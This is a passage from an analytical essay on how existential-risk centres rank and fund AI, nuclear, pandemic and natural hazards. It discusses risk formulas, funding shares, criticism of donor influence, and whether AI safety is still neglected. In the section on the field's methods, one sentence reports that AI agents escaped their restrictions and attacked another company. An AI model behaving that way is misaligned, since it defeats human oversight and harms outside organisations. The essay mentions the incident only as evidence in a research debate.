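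The project produced several narrower reports, such as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable held in July 2025. The final report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), draws on workshops with more than 300 participants. It uses a standard formula from national security:

> risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

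Threat means the people or systems that might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability means the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence means the resulting damage. AI might affect all three. A hacker could attack more targets, a hospital could depend on software that nobody fully understands, and its staff could have less time to respond. Because the formula multiplies the three components, the risk would nearly double if AI raised each by a quarter (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). Reductions multiply in the same way. FAS did not estimate the real values, so the formula is better for finding places to intervene than for ranking risks.

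FAS's approach does not depend on when AGI will arrive, which gives it a practical advantage over arguments that do. *Converging Risks* considers both the view that AI is a powerful but manageable technology, like electricity, and the view that it could become an autonomous power beyond human control. People with either view could support an independent review of AI in a missile warning system.

The project changed at least one participant's priorities. A staff member who came from nuclear nonproliferation wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that they had arrived thinking of existential risk mainly in terms of nuclear weapons and left more interested in how AI acts as a "force multiplier" across several risks.

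Some broad-mandate centers are making similar connections. Daniel Holz, who directs XLab, describes the usual worry as "AI plus something else". He told Physics Today that understanding the threats means looking at "their interconnections". In Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2025) advertised for a part-time research assistant to cover both nuclear war and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. FLI's partnership with FAS shows that a funder can support nuclear and biological work as part of an AI program, but the funder may then favor the parts of those risks that involve AI.

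### Why AI and not war?

Great-power war currently has a better-supported claim than AI to be a major risk factor, because people have at least tried to estimate its contribution. Ord has offered a guess, and *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), by the former Founders Pledge researcher poppinfresh, puts the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100 at 1 to 2 percent. This estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in several specific scenarios, and many of those probabilities are rough guesses. It leaves out the effects of tension without war, which poppinfresh found too uncertain to model. Tension might even reduce some risks by encouraging countries to develop better defenses.

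One of poppinfresh's main open questions was how much of the danger from great-power conflict is due to AI. If AI does most of its damage by worsening relations between states, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram suggests, diplomacy might address that damage along with other causes of war. Their argument could therefore support a center for US-China relations as much as a center for AI.

Other things besides AI can also affect a broad range of risks. Ord considers climate change a risk factor too, though a smaller one than war, and thinks good education may reduce existential risk. He warns that thinking in terms of risk factors could lead people to spread their efforts over almost every worthy cause, including many that already receive far more attention than particular existential risks.

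The stronger argument for focusing on AI is that it is changing quickly and people can still influence how militaries use it. Keeping a particular kind of AI out of missile warning until it passes certain tests is a far narrower task than preventing great-power war. Perry World House also thinks worry about AI could revive cooperation on nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and the conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended in May without a consensus. China and the United States might find it easier to agree on AI than on the size of their arsenals, but they have not yet agreed on anything that either could verify.

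How much this matters depends on what one is trying to prevent. Suppose, generously, that half of all nuclear risk would disappear without AI. Applied to the estimates from Ord and the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters, this gives AI the following contributions:

| Estimate | Risk from nuclear war | AI's contribution to it | Risk from AI itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.05 points | 10% |
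| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.074% | 0.037 points | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | 4% | 2 points | 2.13% |

For Ord, AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war adds almost nothing to the case for working on AI. Even for the superforecasters, it adds only about a tenth to the extinction risk from AI. But it nearly doubles AI's importance for someone trying to prevent any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The argument is therefore much stronger for a center that ranks global catastrophic risks than for one that cares only about permanent catastrophes. AI's effects on pandemics could change the totals, especially for Ord, who considers engineered pathogens far more dangerous than nuclear war.

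### Replacing nuclear programs or adding to them

If AI makes nuclear war more likely, ordinary work to prevent it becomes more valuable. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it. A treaty that halves the chance would lower it by half a percentage point without AI and by a full point with AI. In the case with AI, the treaty would reduce the risk as much as removing AI's effect completely. The same reasoning applies to any program that reduces a danger AI multiplies, including biosecurity.

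AI seems to account for only part of the nuclear danger, and nuclear specialists still seem to have useful work to do, so closing a nuclear program to pay for an AI program does not seem justified. Perry World House blames the failure to extend arms control partly on Russia's war in Ukraine and China's nuclear buildup. It also points to the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and the failure to negotiate an end to Iran's nuclear program. A researcher who knew only about AI would be of limited help with any of these problems.

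Adding AI expertise is easier to justify. Studying how AI affects nuclear risk requires understanding both why a model makes mistakes and what an officer does after an alarm. FAS's project drew on both its existing nuclear team and its AI team. A smaller center might have to choose between hiring an AI specialist and replacing a nuclear specialist who leaves. The argument that AI raises other risks is a reason to hire the AI specialist only if the center or a partner still has someone who knows how nuclear forces work.

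## The case for studying many risks together

A center with both AI and nuclear specialists still leaves out pandemics, volcanic eruptions and most other ways civilization could fail. The case for covering all of them is that many catastrophes would kill people through the same breakdowns, that extra money for any one risk achieves less and less, and that experts may be wrong about which risk comes first. Many of the people who make this case work at organizations that study several risks, such as CSER and GCRI, so they have much the same stake in breadth that AI researchers have in AI.

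### Shared vulnerabilities

Early research on existential risk usually started with one hazard and traced how it might kill everyone. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter they first presented at a CSER conference in 2016, borrow a different approach from the study of ordinary disasters:

> existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the two. For example, an earthquake is a risk to a town only if the town lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions can't withstand the earthquake.

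Some researchers add a fourth component, response, meaning what people do to reduce the risk. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) instead counts response under the other three, since a good rescue service makes a town less vulnerable. The choice makes little practical difference, because either way people can intervene in several places besides the hazard itself.

As in FAS's formula, the components multiply, so reducing one vulnerability reduces the risk from every hazard that acts through it. Suppose nuclear war causes 60 percent of the deaths expected from global crop failures, and eruptions and asteroids cause the other 40 percent. A treaty that halved the chance of nuclear war would prevent 30 percent of these deaths, while a food program that halved the death toll of any crop failure would prevent 50 percent. But the treaty would also prevent deaths from blast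 and radiation, so it might still be the better choice.

Different disasters can expose the same weaknesses in energy systems and government. A solar storm or a cyberattack could shut down a centralized power grid. CSER co-founder Martin Rees told Physics Today that one of his worst nightmares is a breakdown of the global electricity and internet networks. Distrust of the authorities can ruin the response to almost any disaster.

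Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how people create them. Some result from failing to act, such as the lack of a system to deflect asteroids. Others result from carelessness. For example, much of the world depends on a few staple crops, which an engineered plant disease might destroy. A few are deliberate, such as the United States' policy of keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which strengthens deterrence but makes accidental war more likely. Liu and colleagues worry that researchers who look only for spectacular hazards will miss "boring apocalypses", in which slow, ordinary problems weaken a society until a minor shock makes it collapse.

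They concede that vulnerability hardly matters for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI belongs in this group. Backup power and food stores would help people survive a cyberattack by AI agents but would do little against a superintelligent system that could outmaneuver every human defense. Since Ord attributes more than half of all existential risk to AI, reducing shared vulnerabilities might leave most of the risk he worries about unchanged. The argument is stronger for a center that ranks global catastrophic risks.

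### Food without sunlight

A plan to feed people when something blocks the sun is the best example of a measure that would help in several catastrophes. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, describe each catastrophe by the critical system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, for example, damages the food system by cutting off sunlight, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the failure is that nobody deflected the asteroid. They applied the first two parts to eight scenarios, including pandemics, ecosystem collapse and weaponized AI, and found that asteroid impacts, very large eruptions and nuclear wars all threaten food in the same way, by blocking sunlight.

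The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies foods that need little or no sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Stephen Luby's methane bioreactor at Stanford is based on a similar idea.

An example shows how much food such alternatives would have to supply. Suppose a country has four months of food stored when the sky darkens, and the next year's harvest is a fifth of normal. The stores and the harvest together provide 6.4 months of food, which leaves 5.6 months of the year uncovered. Feeding people the grain meant for livestock might cover another two months, reducing the gap to 3.6. If alternative foods take three months to start up, they must then supply 40 percent of what people eat for the remaining nine. The gap is the same whether soot, dust or volcanic sulfur blocks the sun.

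The plan would work better in some cases than in others. A nuclear war might destroy the factories and ports it relies on. Astronomers might see an asteroid coming years ahead, while an eruption could leave much less time to prepare. The plan also needs factory workers, so it would be of limited use in a pandemic that kept them at home.

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure is not a priority just because it helps against several risks, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each disaster also matter. But they argue that alternative foods may deserve more attention than they seem to when people consider each hazard separately. Research on food security and resilience also drew directly on the founding texts of existential-risk research, according to Jehn and colleagues, some of whom work at ALLFED. A broad field helped start a line of work that specialists in volcanoes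 or nuclear weapons might not have started on their own.

### All-hazards policy

Governments can also plan for many risks together. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new "all-hazards" approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, argues that nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and other threats share causes such as geopolitical competition and technological progress, and raise similar problems for policymakers. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that policy often deals with one risk at a time and so misses measures that would reduce several.

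Some governments have started to plan this way. The United States passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which requires national disaster planning to account for such risks. New Zealand published a draft briefing on long-term hazards in 2025, but Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticize it for concentrating on familiar local disasters and leaving out nuclear war, large eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. A nuclear war could cut off imports even to a country far from any likely target.

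Founders Pledge, through its members and a fund for global catastrophic risks, gave $550,000 to help launch Global Shield, an international advocacy group that covers these risks in general. According to *Jobe Solomon*, RUSI's profile of the group's director of NATO policy, Global Shield wants to turn NATO members' resilience commitments into enforceable standards. These are small steps, and nobody yet knows whether all-hazards laws work better than separate plans for each disaster.

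Besides shared weaknesses, recent research studies how one failure causes another. Sundaram and Mani (2025) describe this as a third wave of the field in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office (UNDRR). The first wave consisted of scientists who warned about particular dangers such as nuclear weapons, and the second was largely philosophical. The third treats catastrophe as a property of complex networks. For example, a power failure might stop water pumps, and the resulting shortage might cause unrest that delays repairs to the grid. Someone who studied only power stations would underestimate the damage. But models with more links are harder to test, and UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential* relied on a literature review and expert opinion to look for common features of the worst hazards.

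### Diminishing returns

The Government of Canada's *Global Existential Risks* (2023) reduces the policy debate to how governments should divide limited money and attention among threats with different probabilities and timelines. One can answer the part about probabilities with a simple model. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same percentage of the original risk, say 5 percent. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million:

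> risk removed = r × p × log₂(m)
>
> value of the last dollar is proportional to p ÷ m

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *m* is the money spent on preventing it, and *r* is the fraction of the risk that each doubling removes. If the last dollar did more good when spent on one risk than on another, moving money to the first would help. The best division therefore makes *p* ÷ *m* the same for every risk, so each risk's share of the money matches its share of the total probability.

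Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 13.5 percent. AI accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so it should get about 74 percent of the money, with 25 percent for pandemics and 0.7 percent each for nuclear war and climate change. This split matches Ord's rule of thumb for equally tractable risks. Even people who fully accept his figures shouldn't spend everything on AI, but they should spend almost everything on AI and pandemics, so the argument supports working on those two risks much more than working on all four.

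The formula gives different results with estimates from the Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent from AI, 0.074 percent from nuclear weapons and roughly 0.01 percent from engineered pathogens. The table compares the results for both sets of estimates with two records of actual grants.

| | AI | Biological risks | Nuclear, climate and other risks |
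| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formula with Ord's figures | 74% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Formula with superforecasters' figures (no climate estimate) | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Open Philanthropy grants up to December 2021 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 (another 6% went to various causes) | 86% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

The Open Philanthropy shares come from totals that Cremer and Kemp took from its database: $196 million for AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for global catastrophic risks in general. Not all the AI grants were about existential risk. This older portfolio gave AI a smaller share than either set of estimates would justify, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent round gave it a larger one. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, fell between the two in 2025, when AI received 84 percent of its combined commitments to AI and biosecurity, compared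 with 75 percent on Ord's figures. The 84 percent share would be right if a given percentage increase in funding reduced AI risk by about 1.8 times as large a percentage as pandemic risk, or if AI had become that much more dangerous relative to pandemics since 2020, and neither is far-fetched.

However, the formula applies to everyone's spending combined, so a single funder's ideal portfolio may be very different. On Ord's figures, preventing nuclear war should get a hundredth as much money as AI. If governments and other donors already spend more than that on it, an extra dollar should go to AI. The same reasoning could justify giving nothing to climate change, which already attracts large sums.

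The model also assumes that the first few dollars spent on any risk are extremely valuable, so its optimal allocation always includes some spending on every risk. In practice, a very small budget may achieve nothing. A 0.7 percent share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would have been about $250,000, which might pay for one or two researchers but not a program on nuclear risk.

Ethics can change the shares even more than the probabilities do. Baum proposes weighting each catastrophe by its long-term harm relative to extinction's, from 0 for negligible harm to 1 for harm as bad as extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe short of extinction, so on their figures nuclear war would deserve a larger share than AI if such catastrophes had a weight above about 0.14. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very likely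 recover from most collapses, which implies a low weight. Baum is less optimistic and notes that the question has received little analysis.

### If the ranking is wrong

Rankings of existential risks have changed before. In 2002, Bostrom ranked the danger from nanotechnology first, and a center that had hired only nanotechnology experts for that reason would have struggled to adapt.

Baum argues that researchers may also have ranked natural hazards too low. Researchers usually rank them low because humans have survived eruptions, asteroids and natural diseases for about 200,000 years, so these are unlikely to wipe us out soon. A standard way to estimate the yearly probability of an event that has never happened is to divide 1 by three times the number of years without one. For human extinction, this gives about 0.2 percent per thousand years.

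But early humans did not depend on power grids or imported food, so their survival shows little about whether modern civilization would withstand the same hazards. Civilization in any form is only about 10,000 years old, and the same formula applied to that period gives about 3 percent per thousand years for a global collapse. History is therefore much less reassuring about collapse than about extinction, though this figure doesn't show that a collapse is that likely.

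Suppose a funder has to choose between Ord's figures and the superforecasters', leaving out climate change. The table shows how much of its budget the funder would in effect waste under the diminishing-returns model if it chose the wrong figures, compared with the best division of the money.

| Funder's division of the money | Waste if Ord is right | Waste if the superforecasters are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
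| Ord's shares | 0% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' shares | 40% | 0% |
| Halfway between them | 9% | 10% |

The halfway division gives 78 percent to AI, 13 percent to pandemics and 8 percent to nuclear war. It is never the best choice, but it wastes at most a tenth of the budget, while backing the wrong forecast wastes two-fifths. Most of the loss comes from neglecting a risk almost completely, so modest programs on pandemics and nuclear war prevent much of it.

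A weakness of this argument is that misallocating money would do far more harm if Ord is right than if the superforecasters are, because there would be about 29 times as much risk to remove. A funder that thought both views equally likely and wanted only to reduce expected risk as much as possible would therefore choose almost exactly Ord's shares. The halfway division makes sense for a funder that also wants to avoid wasting much of its money whichever view is correct.

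### Specialist centers and short timelines

All three arguments could be right about the field as a whole without applying to each center. One group can study AI, another pandemics and a third volcanoes, and each may do better work because its staff specialize. Single-risk organizations are already more common than broad ones, and the published literature still covers many subjects, so the field can be diverse without every center studying every risk.

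Specialists may reject projects that would be worthwhile for the field as a whole. Suppose an emergency food plan costs $10 million and provides benefits worth $6 million against each of three hazards: nuclear war, eruptions and asteroids. A funder interested in only one hazard would turn the plan down, although its total benefit is $18 million. Someone has to notice the overlap and bring the funders together, which is a good reason to keep a few broad centers, though not to make every center broad.

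Short AI timelines are a more serious objection to studying many risks. If there is a 50 percent chance that AGI will arrive before a project produces results and make it irrelevant, the project is worth half as much as it would otherwise be. CSER's planned PhD program, for example, might produce results too late.

Amadae, CSER's director, defended the center's approach in June 2026 without relying on any forecast about AI. Amadae argued that the effects of different risks "spill over and can be intertwined", so studying them together "enables a broader-minded analysis" and points to ways of building resilience at every level of government. This is a good answer to people who think each hazard needs its own experts, but it gives no reason for a center to start slow projects if AGI is only a few years away.

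Supporters of studying many risks can reply that some of their work is quick. CSER researchers already advise government agencies, and a country could write an emergency food plan within a year or two. If the race to build AGI makes war between the great powers more likely, such a plan could be most valuable in the years just before AGI arrives.

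## The criticism that donors and a small community set the priority

Some critics think AI tops the field's list of priorities because a few people who made fortunes in technology, and a small group of like-minded researchers, put it there. They doubt that comparisons of probability and cost ever decided the order.

This criticism combines several claims, and some may be true while others are false. One is that donors caused the shift toward AI. Others are that the researchers hold values most people reject, or that their methods favor speculative dangers. Another is that a small group has no right to choose for everyone, even if it chooses well. None of these claims would prove the priority wrong, since donors can fund the right research for strange reasons.

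### Money, values and methods

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp first circulated *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when Cremer worked at FHI and Kemp at CSER. The paper traces much of the field's money to a handful of people. FLI began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later launched a $25 million AI safety program with support from Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Tallinn co-founded CSER, and Musk sat on its advisory board. Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $14 million. This dependence is not in serious dispute. *Existential security* (Hobson 2023) also describes large amounts of funding from prominent individuals and foundations.

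Cremer and Kemp argue that the donors and the most influential researchers share an outlook, the "techno-utopian approach", but do not accuse donors of dictating results. The approach has three parts: people should use technology to become more than human, a future with more happy beings is better, and effects on the distant future matter most. On this view, failing to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. A peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. They cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

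Their objection to the field's methods is more specific to AI. To show that a hazard is existential, researchers usually have to describe how it could kill everyone or ruin civilization for good. Climate scientists have enough data to rule out many such scenarios, but researchers can imagine far more of them for a machine that nobody has built. They warn that a field that searches for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative of all the cases for major risks in his book.

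This objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. AI agents have since escaped their restrictions and attacked another company, so a loss of control is no longer hypothetical, though the further steps to extinction still are. Cremer and Kemp also noticed that existential-risk scholars would consider banning dangerous biological research but rarely proposed stopping AI. They suspected this was because the techno-utopian future depends on AI. Yet in 2023 FLI, which Musk and Buterin had funded, called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and several of the people most worried about AI now want a longer pause.

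Other researchers raised questions about the field's structure without blaming donors for its priorities. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022), by Lalitha Sundaram and colleagues, asks how scholars can choose which risks to prioritize, what harm their field might do, and how diverse it is. It deliberately gives no definitive answers. Jehn and colleagues say the same few organizations still dominate the field, which makes it hard for people outside the United States and Britain to enter.

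### The charge of a shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a top moral priority. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, about their 2024 paper, they argue that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability, and that nobody can build a safe system without defining its uses.

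Torres names the donors in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, and Musk co-founded OpenAI. So some of the people who paid for research on the dangers of AGI also helped start the race to build it. Gebru had similarly written in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems.

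The critics' history of the field is partly right. Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, and Jehn and colleagues write that many early existential-risk researchers had direct connections to transhumanism. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed as a possible existential risk that intellectually talented people might have too few children. Torres cites this as evidence of the link to eugenics.

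However, the theory is too broad to explain why centers put AI first. Torres attributes the same worldview to people who want to pause AI and to the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing it a moral obligation. If the same beliefs can lead to either conclusion, something else must explain why a center concentrates on the danger. Torres also counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", which makes TESCREALists easy to find among both donors and researchers. And an idea with a bad history can still be correct. Cremer and Kemp concede a similar point about the techno-utopian approach, writing that how few people share a view has no bearing on whether it is right.

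### FHI's money and its change of mind

FHI is a good test of whether donors caused the shift, because its change of subject and its grants can both be dated. It began turning to AI around January 2011, while Bostrom was writing the book that became *Superintelligence*. The table shows the main funding sources that Sandberg lists.

| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Founding the institute and running it |
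| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurer | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76 million | Not stated |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | AI |
| Mid-2010s | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | Unrestricted |
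| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | Unrestricted |

Sandberg says that from 2005 to 2016 about 60 percent of FHI's funding came from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The amounts fit those shares only if one excludes the grants from FLI and the European Research Council. With both included, the Martin School's share would be a little under 40 percent.

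The change of belief came before the large AI grants. FHI had hired two AI safety researchers by the end of 2012. FLI's money arrived in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's two grants came six and seven years after the change. Meanwhile, Amlin was paying FHI to study whether insurers' reliance on the same few catastrophe models could cause a financial crisis.

In FHI's early years, funding drew its researchers away from the subjects they thought most important. Critics of philanthropic funding sometimes overlook that centers dependent on ordinary academic grants also have to study what their funders will pay for.

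Some details are less favorable to FHI. In 2011, the year of the turn toward AI, it secured its second Martin School grant, worth about £400,000 a year, roughly twice as much as the first. The grant was for studying the effects of "future transformative technologies", a description that fits AI well. Bostrom had started the book in 2009, so the grant can't have caused his change of mind, but it may have made the change easier to act on. The private donations are also hard to interpret without knowing who gave them and why. One of FHI's projects from before 2016, the Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, was named after a technology investor.

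The Martin School's money also came from a technology fortune, that of the IT entrepreneur James Martin. He gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for FHI, according to Ough. Cremer and Kemp are therefore right that the field has depended on rich technologists, and it did so from the start. But Martin was interested in many interlocking problems of the century, and FHI's main subject in its first years was human enhancement.

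At least once, researchers influenced a donor before he paid for research. Fortune (2020) reports that Bostrom's views on superintelligent AI influenced Musk, who then donated to FLI. That donation presumably paid for FLI's grant to FHI's researchers. Bostrom's ideas thus helped persuade a donor whose money paid for more work on them. Musk did not have to tell FHI what to study, and nobody outside this small circle had to agree that the work was a priority.

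### Which centers grew

Even if every center chose its subject before the money arrived, donors could still have set the field's priorities by choosing which centers to expand. Suppose there are ten centers with ten researchers each, and two of the centers work on AI. If donors pay for those two to grow to fifty researchers each and the others stay the same size, AI's share of researchers rises from 20 percent to 56 percent. No center has changed its subject to please a donor, so a historian who studied the centers one at a time could miss the donors' influence.

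FHI's growth fits this pattern. The institute grew from a handful of researchers in its early years to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy's two grants totaled £14.9 million, more than three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors combined had given by 2016. FHI could spend the new money as it liked. It used part of its larger budget for biosafety and population ethics, but AI governance became its largest team. GCRI, which kept a broad research agenda, shrank to one person.

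Two centers can't establish a pattern, especially since GCRI's director blamed himself for much of its decline. The applications that large donors rejected would be better evidence. If donors regularly turned down strong proposals on nuclear war or general resilience in favor of weaker ones on AI, the critics would have a good case. If few such proposals existed, researchers rather than donors would be responsible for the shortage.

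FHI's end also shows the limits of a donor's power. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. The university reacted badly, FHI staff told Ough, who was writing for a magazine that Open Philanthropy also funds. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million because the Faculty of Philosophy restricted hiring.

Private donors are no longer the only source of money for AI safety. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research, but it also mentions the British Alignment Project, which several governments back. Critics could answer that governments learned this priority from the same community. Cremer and Kemp pointed out in 2021 that think tanks were already passing existential-risk scholars' advice to the British government.

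### Who writes and who gets cited

In the count by Jehn and colleagues, papers on AI have a wider range of authors than papers on the field's foundations or food security. This suggests that a clique isn't responsible for the emphasis on AI, since one might then expect a few people to write most of the AI papers. Kemp and Sundaram co-wrote the study, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as a defense of the field by people who dislike the criticism.

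Influence is more concentrated than authorship. Jehn and colleagues consider Bostrom, Ord and Cirkovic the most influential researchers to date, based on citations and similar measures. *Superintelligence* has more citations than the other famous books and papers they discuss. Papers on the field's foundations and papers on AI also cite many of the same works, probably because many early scholars were particularly interested in AI. Newcomers therefore learn what existential risk means largely from people who already ranked AI among the top risks.

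The field is also fairly homogeneous. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 percent of the publications, and around three-quarters of the authors are men, judging by their first names. The ten most prolific are all men. But this does not explain the emphasis on AI. Men make up an even larger share, about 85 percent, of the authors who write about food security, which in this field means how to feed people after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption.

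### How funders and researchers answer

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a detailed reply to Cremer and Kemp. It defends its choice of causes in general by saying that it compares their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Some effective altruists have answered Gebru more directly, disputing her view that investors' financial interests have captured AI safety research. FLI's call for a pause supports their argument, because a pause would cost most AI investors money, though it could help a company that had fallen behind.

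Ord answers the charge about values by saying that his definition of existential risk does not specify what humanity's potential is. He argues that people should first make themselves safe and then take time to decide together what future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. Their objection is serious for risks like permanent stagnation, which some people would not consider a catastrophe. It matters much less for extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree almost everyone wants to avoid. Someone with no interest in space colonies or digital minds can still object to the deaths of 8 billion people. Jehn and colleagues also cite Baum's conclusion that most measures against global catastrophes are justified by their near-term benefits alone.

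The disagreement is then largely about probabilities, and people outside the community partly share its view of them. The Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters, few of whom had links to effective altruism, also ranked AI first among causes of extinction, though they thought extinction far less likely than Ord does. One can therefore explain AI's top ranking among extinction risks without appealing to a small community's influence. That influence may help explain why the field concentrates on extinction rather than lesser catastrophes, and why so many of its members think extinction is likely.

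The question of who should decide remains even if the ranking is right. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider the field's policy recommendations, because citizens will bear the risks. They also expect democratic decisions to be more accurate, citing models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a less diverse group whose members are individually better. These models probably do not apply to AI risk, because their problem-solvers can tell when they have found a better answer, while nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

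Citizens are better placed to decide which harms matter most. Their choice could determine whether AI ranks above nuclear war on the superforecasters' figures, though AI would probably rank first on Ord's figures whatever they chose.

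## Is AI risk still neglected after 2023?

One of the best arguments for prioritizing AI risk used to be that hardly anyone else was working on it. In 2014, FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit, did almost all the work, spending $1.75 million between them. Since 2023, governments, AI companies and large foundations have taken up the subject. A center that studies many risks might therefore do more good by having its next researcher study something else.

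### What the next dollar buys

If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, as in the earlier model for dividing money among several risks, a tenfold increase in spending cuts that value to a tenth, unless the risk has grown or become easier to reduce. If the risk has doubled, the value falls only to a fifth.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) provides the best estimate of spending in the early years, at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The estimate covers only work explicitly meant to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. There seems to be no headcount for 2015, but at $100,000 a person, that year's spending would have paid for about 30 people. At the end of 2016, the largest technical team, at MIRI, had only seven research fellows.

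AI safety spending in 2022 was unusual because the FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave projects about $32 million between February and August, then closed when the exchange went bankrupt. Spending in 2023 is a better guide. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $30 million, and the smaller Long-Term Future Fund $4 million. Safety teams at AI companies cost about $32 million a year, and universities added perhaps $11 million. Allowing for some double counting, the total is about $120 million.

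Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers, with a 90 percent chance that the number was between 200 and 1,000. An unofficial count also found 400 in 2022 and, when updated, about 1,100 in 2025.

The funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* account for about $500 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2025 total uses Coefficient Giving's own figure instead of the bulletin's estimate. The last two columns of the table assume that the risk and its tractability have not changed since 2015.

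| | Spending | People | Value of next dollar | Value of next person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | about 30 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 (people) and 2023 (spending) | about $120 million | 400 | 1/37 | 1/13 |
| 2025 | about $500 million | 1,100 | 1/150 | 1/37 |
| 2026, expected | about $1.8 billion | – | 1/550 | – |

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The last two totals exclude company and government spending, but include multi-year grants and some money that passes through two funders. Estimates also differ because they define AI safety funding differently. One estimate in a discussion of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at $63.6 million in 2024, while the funder's own, broader figure is $168 million. Growth since 2023 may therefore be only half as fast as the table suggests, which would still be very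 fast.

The headcounts are rough as well. The 2025 count misses many academics and Chinese researchers. It also includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. Todd is confident that thousands of people, rather than tens of thousands, work on the risk that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals.

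Funding for work on AI risk has grown faster than the number of people doing it, partly because each person now costs more. The Centre for Effective Altruism noted in 2017 that a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much without doing ten times as much good. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for higher salaries and more computing power, and says its main limit is staff time. A talented new researcher or grantmaker may therefore still be very valuable, even if another small donation isn't.

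### Compared with what?

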